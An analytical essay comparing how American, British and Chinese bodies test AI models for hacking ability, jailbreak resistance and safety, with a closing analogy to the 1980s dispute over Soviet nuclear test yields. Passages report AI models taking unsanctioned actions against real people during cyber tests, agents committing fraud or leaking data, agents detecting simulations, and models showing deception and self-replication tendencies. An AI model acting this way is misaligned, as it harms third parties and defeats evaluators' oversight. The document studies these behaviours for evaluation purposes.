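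Selective publication can mislead readers even when every figure is correct. An evaluator might test ten American and ten Chinese models and find a serious security flaw in four of each. If it published only the ten Chinese reports, the public would learn of four flawed models, all Chinese, although the rate was 40% for both countries. The distortion would be worse if it published only the four Chinese reports that found flaws, because readers would then see a flaw in every model reported.

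CAISI does not go that far, as its favourable findings on GLM-5.2 show. Its comparisons of capability are also fairly safe from selective publication, because American and Chinese models attempt the same tasks and their scores appear side by side. The problem is mainly with flaws, since a weakness found only in one American model is unlikely to show up in a report that CAISI designed around a Chinese one. If CAISI listed every model it had tested, even without the results, readers would know how many reports were unpublished.

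### Secrecy and its limits

Some results should stay private. A detailed report can show attackers which model to choose and which jailbreak gets past its safeguards. Publishing every bad result might also lead developers to stop voluntarily sharing unreleased models with the government. The June order therefore provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

Both arguments apply more to closed American models than to open Chinese ones. Anyone with the hardware can measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and Z.ai gave CAISI nothing in confidence. Even an impartial American evaluator might therefore publish more about Chinese models.

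But these arguments mostly justify leaving out details or delaying a report until the developer has fixed the problem. They do not justify withholding a report permanently. An attacker cannot learn how to carry out a jailbreak from its success rate. CAISI's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the reported reason for the pause. The Journal named Mythos as a source of the worry, yet five weeks later CAISI published Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench.

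Budd argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that reports on the flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The first reason applies to models from any country, but the second supports publishing results about rivals. Both of the CAISI evaluations that the letter cites are of DeepSeek. If the White House accepted only the second reason, it would have no reason to change the current pattern of publishing results about rivals.

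Secrecy also makes it harder to answer doubts about the government's motives. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's capacity to oversee AI risks. Outsiders can at least partly check a published benchmark but have to trust a classified one, so the NSA's results could not settle a disagreement with Beijing, however good they may be.

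### A report within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to publish much faster. Its report on Chinese AI, *Red Lines* (2026), proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial translation.

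There is a good argument for testing and publishing quickly, because developers can start building on an open-weight model the day it comes out, and nobody can recall the copies they download. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later.

CAISI's faster reports had larger gaps. It published the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation about a week after the model came out, with one cyber benchmark only partly run. The Kimi K3 report, which UK AISI and CAISI labelled preliminary, also took a week and tested only hacking. Haste may not have caused all of these gaps, but a three-day limit would probably create more.

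Checking that the set-up is right takes longer than running the tests, because an evaluator with enough computers can run many tasks at once. A team with a three-day deadline could easily miss a detail like the prompt format that affected GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Security testers also need time to develop new attacks. A rushed report on GLM-5.2 might have included only the publicly known hijacking attacks, which all failed, and made the model look safer than it was. An evaluator could still usefully publish a report within 72 hours to announce flaws it has demonstrated, provided that it treats everything else as provisional.

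The proposal has already drawn suspicion in China. The editors of the magazine Wenhua Zongheng, who produced the translation on Huxiu, wrote that the report's account of security threats ultimately serves to lobby the US government to suppress China. This reading has some basis, since CNAS also wants allies to act together against the global spread of Chinese AI. If the Commerce Department timed its assessments to Chinese product launches, such readers would be harder to persuade that the tests were neutral.

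### How Britain decides

Formally, UK AISI is hardly more independent than CAISI. It is part of a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it too relies on developers' cooperation. It describes agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states its aim as a "shared understanding among governments, industry, and the public", but there appears to be no public rule on which results the institute must release.

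In practice, UK AISI publishes more about American models. In April 2026 it released an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. In August it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It changed its test procedures as a result. The disclosure was awkward for the institute and for the two companies, whose cooperation it needs.

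This disclosure is better evidence of independence than anything CAISI has published about an American model. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so it was less damaging to Britain than a similar disclosure would have been to the US government. Publishing a damaging result about a leading British company, or one that a British minister wanted to keep quiet, would be stronger evidence. No such case appears to have become public.

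## Chinese evaluations of American models

Chinese researchers test American models too, usually alongside Chinese ones. Research laboratories and a social enterprise, Concordia AI, do most of this work. The two most substantial efforts come from Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. CAISI has published technical reports on DeepSeek, but no Chinese ministry or security agency seems to have published a similar report on an American model.

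### The Shanghai laboratory's reports

The laboratory's first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, appeared in July 2025 and covers 18 models, of which nine are American, eight Chinese and one French. All the Chinese models and four of the American ones, Meta's Llama models, are open-weight. The other five American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are closed.

The researchers studied seven kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological and chemical harm, manipulation of opinion, deception, AI research outside human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. They judged models against a red line, which is an outcome nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line, which is an early warning in the form of a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. They drew the lines by considering where a model runs, where the threat comes from and what abilities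 the harm would require. A model below the yellow line is fit for routine use with monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend work on it or withdraw it.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models rank them against American ones but set no limit on how much hacking ability is acceptable. The Shanghai researchers also try to decide how much is too much, regardless of which country the model comes from.

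No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed it for manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed it. These verdicts describe the whole group rather than American models in particular.

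*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. It left out DeepSeek, the company whose models CAISI had studied most closely.

Their main hacking test, PACEbench, has 32 simulated targets with known software flaws. In 17 of them, the model attacks a single vulnerable machine. Another seven have several machines, usually including some secure ones, so the model must find the weak ones. In five, it must break into one machine to reach the next, and in the last three, a firewall protects the target. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and the groups of seven and five targets each count for 30% of it.

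| Model | Country | Single machine | Several machines | Chained | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | China | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | China | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
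| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | US | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The laboratory gave every model, Chinese or American, the same agent software, up to five attempts at each task and the same step limits. Two American models came first, but Gemini 3 Pro finished behind three Chinese models, and Grok-4 came last and solved only one of the 17 single-machine tasks. Grok-4's low score could be due to a lack of skill, refusals or an unsuitable set-up, so its developer, xAI, could make the same complaint about the agent software that Florian Brand made about CAISI's.

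The report is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but three models have credit in their table for one firewall task out of three. They name Seed-OSS as the worst performer, although Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower. Their formula counts each of the five chained tasks as a success or a failure, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2. Scores such as 0.067 suggest that somebody gave partial credit.

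These mistakes don't change the ranking. If every firewall score were zero, all ten models would stay in the same order. But GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-max would shrink from 0.09 to about 0.02, which is too small to mean much on 32 tasks. Claude would keep a lead of about 0.08.

### Concordia's monitoring platform

Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Its platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia scores models separately for capability and safety, and tracks a "Risk Index" over time. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, lists American and Chinese models together.

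Concordia rated two American model families, GPT and Claude, as a stable low risk in all four areas, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax showed early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then improved. The sharpest increases were in an American family, xAI's Grok, for loss-of-control risk and a Chinese one, Tencent's Hunyuan, for biological risk.

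Concordia also tested the models' resistance to 31 jailbreak methods. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. The models did worse at refusing dangerous biology questions. On one benchmark, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

Concordia has continued to run the platform. In Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Wagner and Lindblad list a May 2026 report that found safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. A second version of the platform followed in July, and in August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

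Concordia has since developed closer ties with the Chinese developer Z.ai. The two wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November. These ties are worth considering when Concordia rates Z.ai's future GLM models, but they are no reason to doubt the 2025 results, which put American companies ahead.

### What a Chinese evaluator cannot check

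Anthropic blocks users and companies in China, although people there still reach its products through VPNs and proxy services, as *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports. Liu and colleagues describe their agent and its limits in detail, but do not say how they connected to Claude. This matters because a proxy service can alter a prompt or pass it to a cheaper model without telling the customer.

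American and British institutes get much better access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists CAISI and UK AISI among the outside bodies that tested American models and their safeguards before release. CAISI has also had access to versions with some filters turned off. Without such versions, a Chinese evaluator can't tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its filters block 25 of those. The evaluator would record a score of 35, the same score as a weaker model with no filters that can solve only 35. Chinese scores for closed American models are therefore best read as minimum estimates of what the models can do.

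The evaluator also can't be sure which version it tested. Liu and colleagues identify GPT-5.2 by a dated version, 11 December 2025, but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 by name only. Even a dated version stays on the developer's machines, where an outsider can't inspect it. A second laboratory can repeat the test only if the developer keeps the model available and the laboratory's account open.

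The restrictions are tightest for the American models that worry Beijing most. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government promotes open AI abroad but privately fears a closed model it cannot access. For now, Chinese officials have to rely largely on figures from Anthropic and the American and British governments to judge how well Mythos can hack.

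Chinese laboratories could avoid all these problems by testing American open-weight models such as gpt-oss. They could run a fixed version on their own machines and publish a report as thorough as CAISI's on GLM-5.2. The Shanghai laboratory included Llama models in 2025, but all the American models in its 2026 hacking table are closed.

### Testing by Chinese state bodies

Chinese state bodies mainly test domestic products. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, invites Chinese companies to register their models for assessment. According to ChinAI, it planned to run the 2026 tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. This system has no obvious way to include models from foreign developers that don't apply.

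CAICT's safety benchmark has also narrowed. In April 2024 it included categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI found that the May 2025 update reported results only for hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact.

The ministry's state-led benchmark, begun in July 2026, is broader. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is in charge, and that month it invited companies and outside experts to apply to help. It argued that existing frameworks were inadequate and that industry needed a standard testing platform. Chen reported that the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and 31 specific risks. Testers will use human review and automated stress tests, including floods of unusual inputs, to look for data leaks, hallucinations and weaknesses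 to jailbreaks.

The benchmark is meant to help companies comply with rules. None of its six headings covers a model's ability to hack or to help make a weapon, the main subjects of CAISI's national security work. The notice gives no sign that the centre will use the benchmark on American models, but if it did, the scores for content safety and value alignment would raise the same problem as CAISI's "CCP alignment score".

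### Warnings about American products

Chinese agencies have said more about American AI in security warnings than in test reports. On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry manages, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It said the tool could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without consent, and told users of the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, to uninstall them or upgrade.

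The facts behind the warning are largely undisputed. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed a week earlier that it had hidden code in the tool to track users' locations. The company wanted to stop "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. An engineer on Claude Code called the feature an anti-abuse experiment that Anthropic would roll back, according to Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also replied that people in China were not supposed to be using the product.

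"Backdoor" is a loaded word for this code because it usually means a secret way into a system, but Anthropic's code sent information out. Users still had good reason to object to hidden tracking, whatever its purpose. Anthropic did not answer that objection when it replied about who was allowed to use the tool.

The warning, however, concerns the program on the user's computer and provides no evidence about how the Claude model behaves. Eric Hartford made a similar distinction between DeepSeek's weights and its app when he criticised CAISI.

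The warning also came during a wider dispute. Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using Anthropic's tools, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of trying to copy its models. That same week, two US House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models and had written to Cursor and Airbnb (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*).

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a more political statement, naming Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that endangered China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen appears to have offered no test results, and his first concern was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political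 rumours.

The technical part of his warning still has support from two Western evaluators, CAISI and UK AISI, which both found Mythos Preview unusually good at hacking. Their results do not show that the United States intends to use such models against China, which is the most politically important part of his warning.

### Beijing's position on testing

China's official AI principles are easier to find than its rules for testing foreign models. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drew up the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework's five principles include openness and cooperation, "joint governance and shared benefits", and preventing loss of control. The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that self-improving models might develop in ways people can't predict or control.

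The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. A shared list of dangers could help China and the United States agree on what to test.

In China, state bodies write the tests for AI models and companies sign up for them. Beijing favours international cooperation in general terms, but it doesn't appear to have said whether a foreign institute's test of a Chinese model could ever count as valid, or what access to American models it would expect in return. China and the United States opened a dialogue on AI in May 2026, but no agreement on testing each other's models seems to have followed.

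### Where Chinese and American results agree

Specialists abroad noticed the Shanghai laboratory's first report. Import AI wrote that its findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs" on both weapons-related risks and early signs of deception and self-replication. The American government does not appear to have responded to the Shanghai reports or Concordia's, even though those reports contain some of the best support for its claims.

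Chinese and American evaluations agree most on safeguards. Concordia found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently resisted jailbreaks. CAISI had reported in the same quarter that a common jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's R1-0528 than on American models. American models also did better on a Stanford benchmark of responses to harmful requests, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47, according to Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Concordia had no patriotic reason to rank two American companies first, so its result should carry more weight with a sceptical Chinese reader than another American report would.

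The same sources give much less support for ranking countries. Grok-4 scored 0.40 on the Stanford test, below R1, and Concordia recorded a sharp rise in Grok's loss-of-control risk. In January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* found GPT-5.2 consistently strong and the other models, American and Chinese, uneven. OpenAI does well in all these comparisons, and Anthropic does well in those that tested its models, but American developers as a group do not.

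Concordia's data also help test Hartford's suspicion that the real divide is between open and closed models. Concordia found the two groups about equally safe overall, with open-weight models notably worse only in biology. The biology result fits CAISI's later finding that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The two sides also agree on the pattern of capabilities. In the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and OpenAI's o4-mini both scored 86.7% on a mathematics contest. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require several steps and the use of tools, o4-mini scored 61.2% and R1-0528 scored 50.3%. Two months later, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V3.1 was also near the American models in mathematics and well behind on longer tasks. This agreement is slightly less impressive than the one on safeguards, because a finding that American models are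 powerful also suits officials like Chen who present them as a threat.

When Chinese and American evaluators agree, their findings are also less independent than they look. The Shanghai laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, the British software that CAISI uses, and Concordia relied heavily on public benchmarks from American researchers. A flaw in one of those benchmarks could mislead evaluators in both countries.

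Sharing a benchmark doesn't guarantee the same result, either. The highest score that Concordia reported on the Cybench hacking challenges in 2025 was 40.0. CAISI, using its own version of Cybench, scored GPT-5 at 73.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss at 49.5. Concordia had GPT-5 on its platform, so if it ran the model on Cybench, its score was at least 33 points below CAISI's, a difference as large as the one CAISI found between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's V3.1. Filters, budgets or a weaker scaffold could each explain this. Concordia could find out by running gpt-oss on CAISI's published version of Cybench, since neither requires permission to use.

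## Joint testing by the International Network of AI institutes

If Concordia and CAISI ran the same model on the same tasks and compared their records, they could probably explain why their Cybench scores differ so much. An international network of government institutes has made comparisons like this three times since 2024, though never with a Chinese institute.

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's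 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) catalogues what each member did in the three joint exercises that the network had published by October 2026. No Chinese institute appears in its records, although the network tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese. The models the network has named are American or French.

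| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | unnamed |
| Tasks | school mathematics, reading, general knowledge | harmful requests; hacking | fraud and data leaks by AI agents; hacking |
| Languages | 14, for general knowledge only | 10 | 9 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for hacking | Singapore; UK for hacking |
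| Other members known to have run models | none | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

The United States took no part in the third exercise. Its later joint test of Kimi K3 was with Britain alone.

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, three teams gave Llama 3.1 405B the same reading test, SQuAD 2.0. Some of the questions have no answer in the text, to test whether the model will make one up. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the British team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The British and American margins of error were below half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap of more than nine points between their results.

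The difference came from the prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team gave it more prescriptive ones, told it to reason step by step, and spent extra time improving the prompt. The teams therefore measured what the model could do with different amounts of help, and none of them made a mistake.

A nine-point gap is not much smaller than the 12 points by which Opus 4 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified in CAISI's first report. The tests are too different to compare closely, but an evaluator who tuned the prompts for only one country's models could produce a gap of this size without falsifying anything.

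The teams' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also differed by more than five points, but for a different reason. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2, close to the American 96.4. The network called the results aligned, although the British score of 94.8 was still 1.6 points below the American one, a gap about twice the combined margin of error.

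Teams can find a software fault after the test by sharing their logs, but they can't settle a disagreement about prompts that way, because there is no single correct amount of help for a prompt to give the model. The pilot's organisers discussed registering methods before a test and found it useful to report the range of scores that different prompts produce.

### Human and machine graders

The second exercise tested whether models handle harmful requests as well in other languages as they do in English. Singapore ran up to 699 prompts per language, a third model graded the answers, and reviewers from the member institutes checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports that the reviewers and the grading model disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%),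 Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

In the Japanese team's results for one set of 400 prompts, the machine grader's only errors were accepting answers that human reviewers judged unacceptable. It flagged 41 of the first model's 81 unacceptable answers and 11 of the second model's 30. Machine grading alone would therefore have lowered the first model's failure rate from 20% to 10%, and the second's from 7.5% to under 3%. Across the languages, the machine grader most often erred when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

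The human graders weren't a perfect standard either. Four South Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading. A French reviewer thought an answer about defeating copyright protection was detailed enough to use, while the English reviewer thought a similar answer was not. The Canadian reviewer pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright violation used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. These reviewers came from friendly governments and graded fairly uncontroversial material. American and Chinese reviewers grading answers on Taiwan would have much more to disagree about.

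Vij and colleagues, however, attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, not to the reviewers. Attacks that planted conflicting instructions in the prompt worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On the other model, they worked 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. A test in English alone would have missed much of this weakness.

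Britain led a hacking test alongside the language work. This time the members agreed on the prompts and used Inspect from the start, so they didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Testing agents

The network published its third joint exercise alongside its Vancouver meeting in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). One half tested whether agents using simulated tools would commit fraud or leak private data, with 156 tasks in each language. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large closed model behaved acceptably in 46% of cases on average and a smaller open one in 23%.

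Two models graded the agents, and both disagreed with human reviewers far more often than the grader in the second exercise had. The model closer to the humans disagreed with them on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Agents' work is harder to grade than a single answer, but a change in procedure may also have contributed. In the Japanese part of the second exercise, and perhaps elsewhere, reviewers could see the model's verdict while they worked. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main grading sheet. If reviewers in the second exercise were deferring to the model, its disagreement rates understated how often they would have disagreed with it independently.

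The machine graders were generally too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human reviewers. An evaluator who relied on them to compare languages would have underestimated how safe the agents were in Mandarin relative to other languages.

A good safety score can also come from incompetence. In Farsi, the agents often started a harmful task and failed to finish it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

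In the other half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models, called E and F, on hacking. They used CAISI's version of Cybench and an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode, and changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature (more randomness in the output), from 0.55 to 1.15 | E's Intercode score fell by 39%; F's changed little |
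| Token budget doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | almost none |
| Extra reasoning instructions in the prompt | E fell from 67.5% to about 62% on Intercode, F from 56.5% to as low as 50.8%; no significant effect overall |
| Python or command-line tool removed | slight fall; on Intercode without Python, F used 120 times as many tokens |
| Cybench instead of Intercode | E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, F from 56.5% to 8.2% |

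The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, which supports critics who concentrate on which tests CAISI chooses. The temperature result shows that identical settings can treat models unequally. F had additional limits on randomness, which probably protected it when the temperature rose. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models on this point.)

The result on token budgets probably does not apply to stronger models. Models E and F solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and when given more tokens they mostly repeated themselves for longer. UK AISI later allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at its long simulated attacks.

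Errors by the testers caused some of the failures. One Intercode task named the wrong file, which made four of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. This method is crude, and a more capable model might have found a way around many of the faults. But the faults clearly did not affect both models equally, so fixing or dropping the faulty tasks could change the gap between them.

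### Which practices would work between rivals

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the list of agreed practices and open questions that the network published after its San Diego meeting. A longer guide to automated testing followed the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

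Some of the advice in the guide and the exercise reports would help even governments that distrust each other, because each side could check that the other had followed it. Both sides could use the same scoring rule for every model, register the settings before the test, run each task several times, and publish the number of runs with the margin of error. Blind grading would also help if neither side could tell which country's model had written an answer.

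Other advice depends on trust. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows private questions and prompts adapted to each model, and a rival would have to accept both without checking them. Seah and colleagues suggest considering whether to exclude tasks on which faults in the environment repeatedly caused failures. That is sensible, but an evaluator who decides after seeing the scores could drop the tasks on which its own country's models did badly. Rivals would have to agree on the exclusion rule beforehand.

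The hardest open question is how to grade borderline behaviour. Reviewers in the third exercise sometimes disagreed about whether a task was malicious, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a further test of data leaks by agents, which Singapore and South Korea ran partly because of such disagreements. Another problem is that some agents notice they are in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English, including an agent that made up an identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly".

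### Whether China should take part

The best argument for including China comes from the pilot's mathematics test. Three teams got different scores on it, compared their logs and found the cause within weeks. American and Chinese evaluators have similar disagreements and no routine way to resolve them. A Chinese institute would also bring native speakers to the Mandarin tests, where the machine graders behaved unusually.

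Members would reasonably worry about leaks if a Chinese institute joined. The pilot would have posed little risk, since it used an open model and public questions. But in the second exercise France let Britain run an internal hacking benchmark, which France might not have done with a Chinese institute taking part. Comparing logs also exposes the questions, and the log of a successful attack shows how to carry it out. China could therefore join exercises on public benchmarks at low risk, but those exercises would not settle disputes about private tests such as PortBench.

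A second objection is that membership would lend Beijing legitimacy. Chinese officials could cite membership as proof that their testing is independent, even though CAICT does not name the models behind most of its published results. A single joint exercise, with each team publishing its own scores, would give them much less to cite than full membership would.

China might not want to join on the terms that some current members accept. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though the reports may leave out some of their work. A Chinese institute in that position would still have to accept other countries' results.

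The network does not appear to have publicly moved to admit China, and Beijing has been putting its effort into other bodies. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Chinese diplomat in Geneva welcomed a UN-promoted network for building AI capacity, which has a centre at Fudan University among its founding members. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted. The head of a Singaporean digital-economy institute told Xinhua, in an interview about the agreement, that AI risks require "behaviour verification" among other tasks, but the article describes no programme of joint tests.

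Singapore could link the two sides without any country having to join a new group. It helped lead all three exercises, has its own testing software, Moonshot, and has already run a bilateral test with South Korea. It could test an open model with a Chinese institute, repeat the test with an American or British one, and publish all the scores. But even a neutral laboratory can make mistakes, and Singapore's mathematics score in the pilot was six points too low until the three teams found the fault together. Washington and Beijing would both need to see Singapore's logs, or Singapore would first have to show its accuracy on a test with known answers, as laboratories in other fields do.

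## The dispute over Soviet nuclear test yields and the joint experiment of 1988

For most of the 1980s, the United States said the Soviet Union was probably testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. Many seismologists replied that the American estimates of Soviet tests were too high. The government and its critics had much the same seismic records but disagreed about how to convert a signal into the size of an explosion, and they had no Soviet test of independently known size to check the conversion against. In 1988 each government let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and by 1990 the United States had stopped repeating the charge.

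Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield (energy released) of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990, partly because some senators doubted whether the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. Ratification would have reduced that doubt, because the treaty then required each side to hand over the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

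*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Both writers were involved in the issue. Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that ran its own monitoring project in the Soviet Union, and Gregory van der Vink had directed a study of the question for Congress. Their explanation of the seismology is easier to check than that of the motives.

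### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure how far these waves move the ground at many distant stations, correct for distance, and take a logarithm. The average is the explosion's magnitude, mb. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula of the form

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y),

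where Y is the yield in kilotons. They find the constants a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. The United States had such data mainly from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The constants depend on the rock far below the test site. Nevada is geologically active, and the hot rock beneath it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan, so applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test overestimates its yield.

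Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give later published formulas for both sites:

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y)

For a magnitude of 6.1, the Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀(Y) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, or about 160 kilotons. The Nevada formula gives (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk result is close enough to the limit that measurement error could explain the difference, but the Nevada result looks like a flagrant violation.

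American officials knew about this problem early. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the rock absorbs less energy than in Nevada. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

### Half a correction

When the treaty's 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored nuclear tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the difference in rock. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests.

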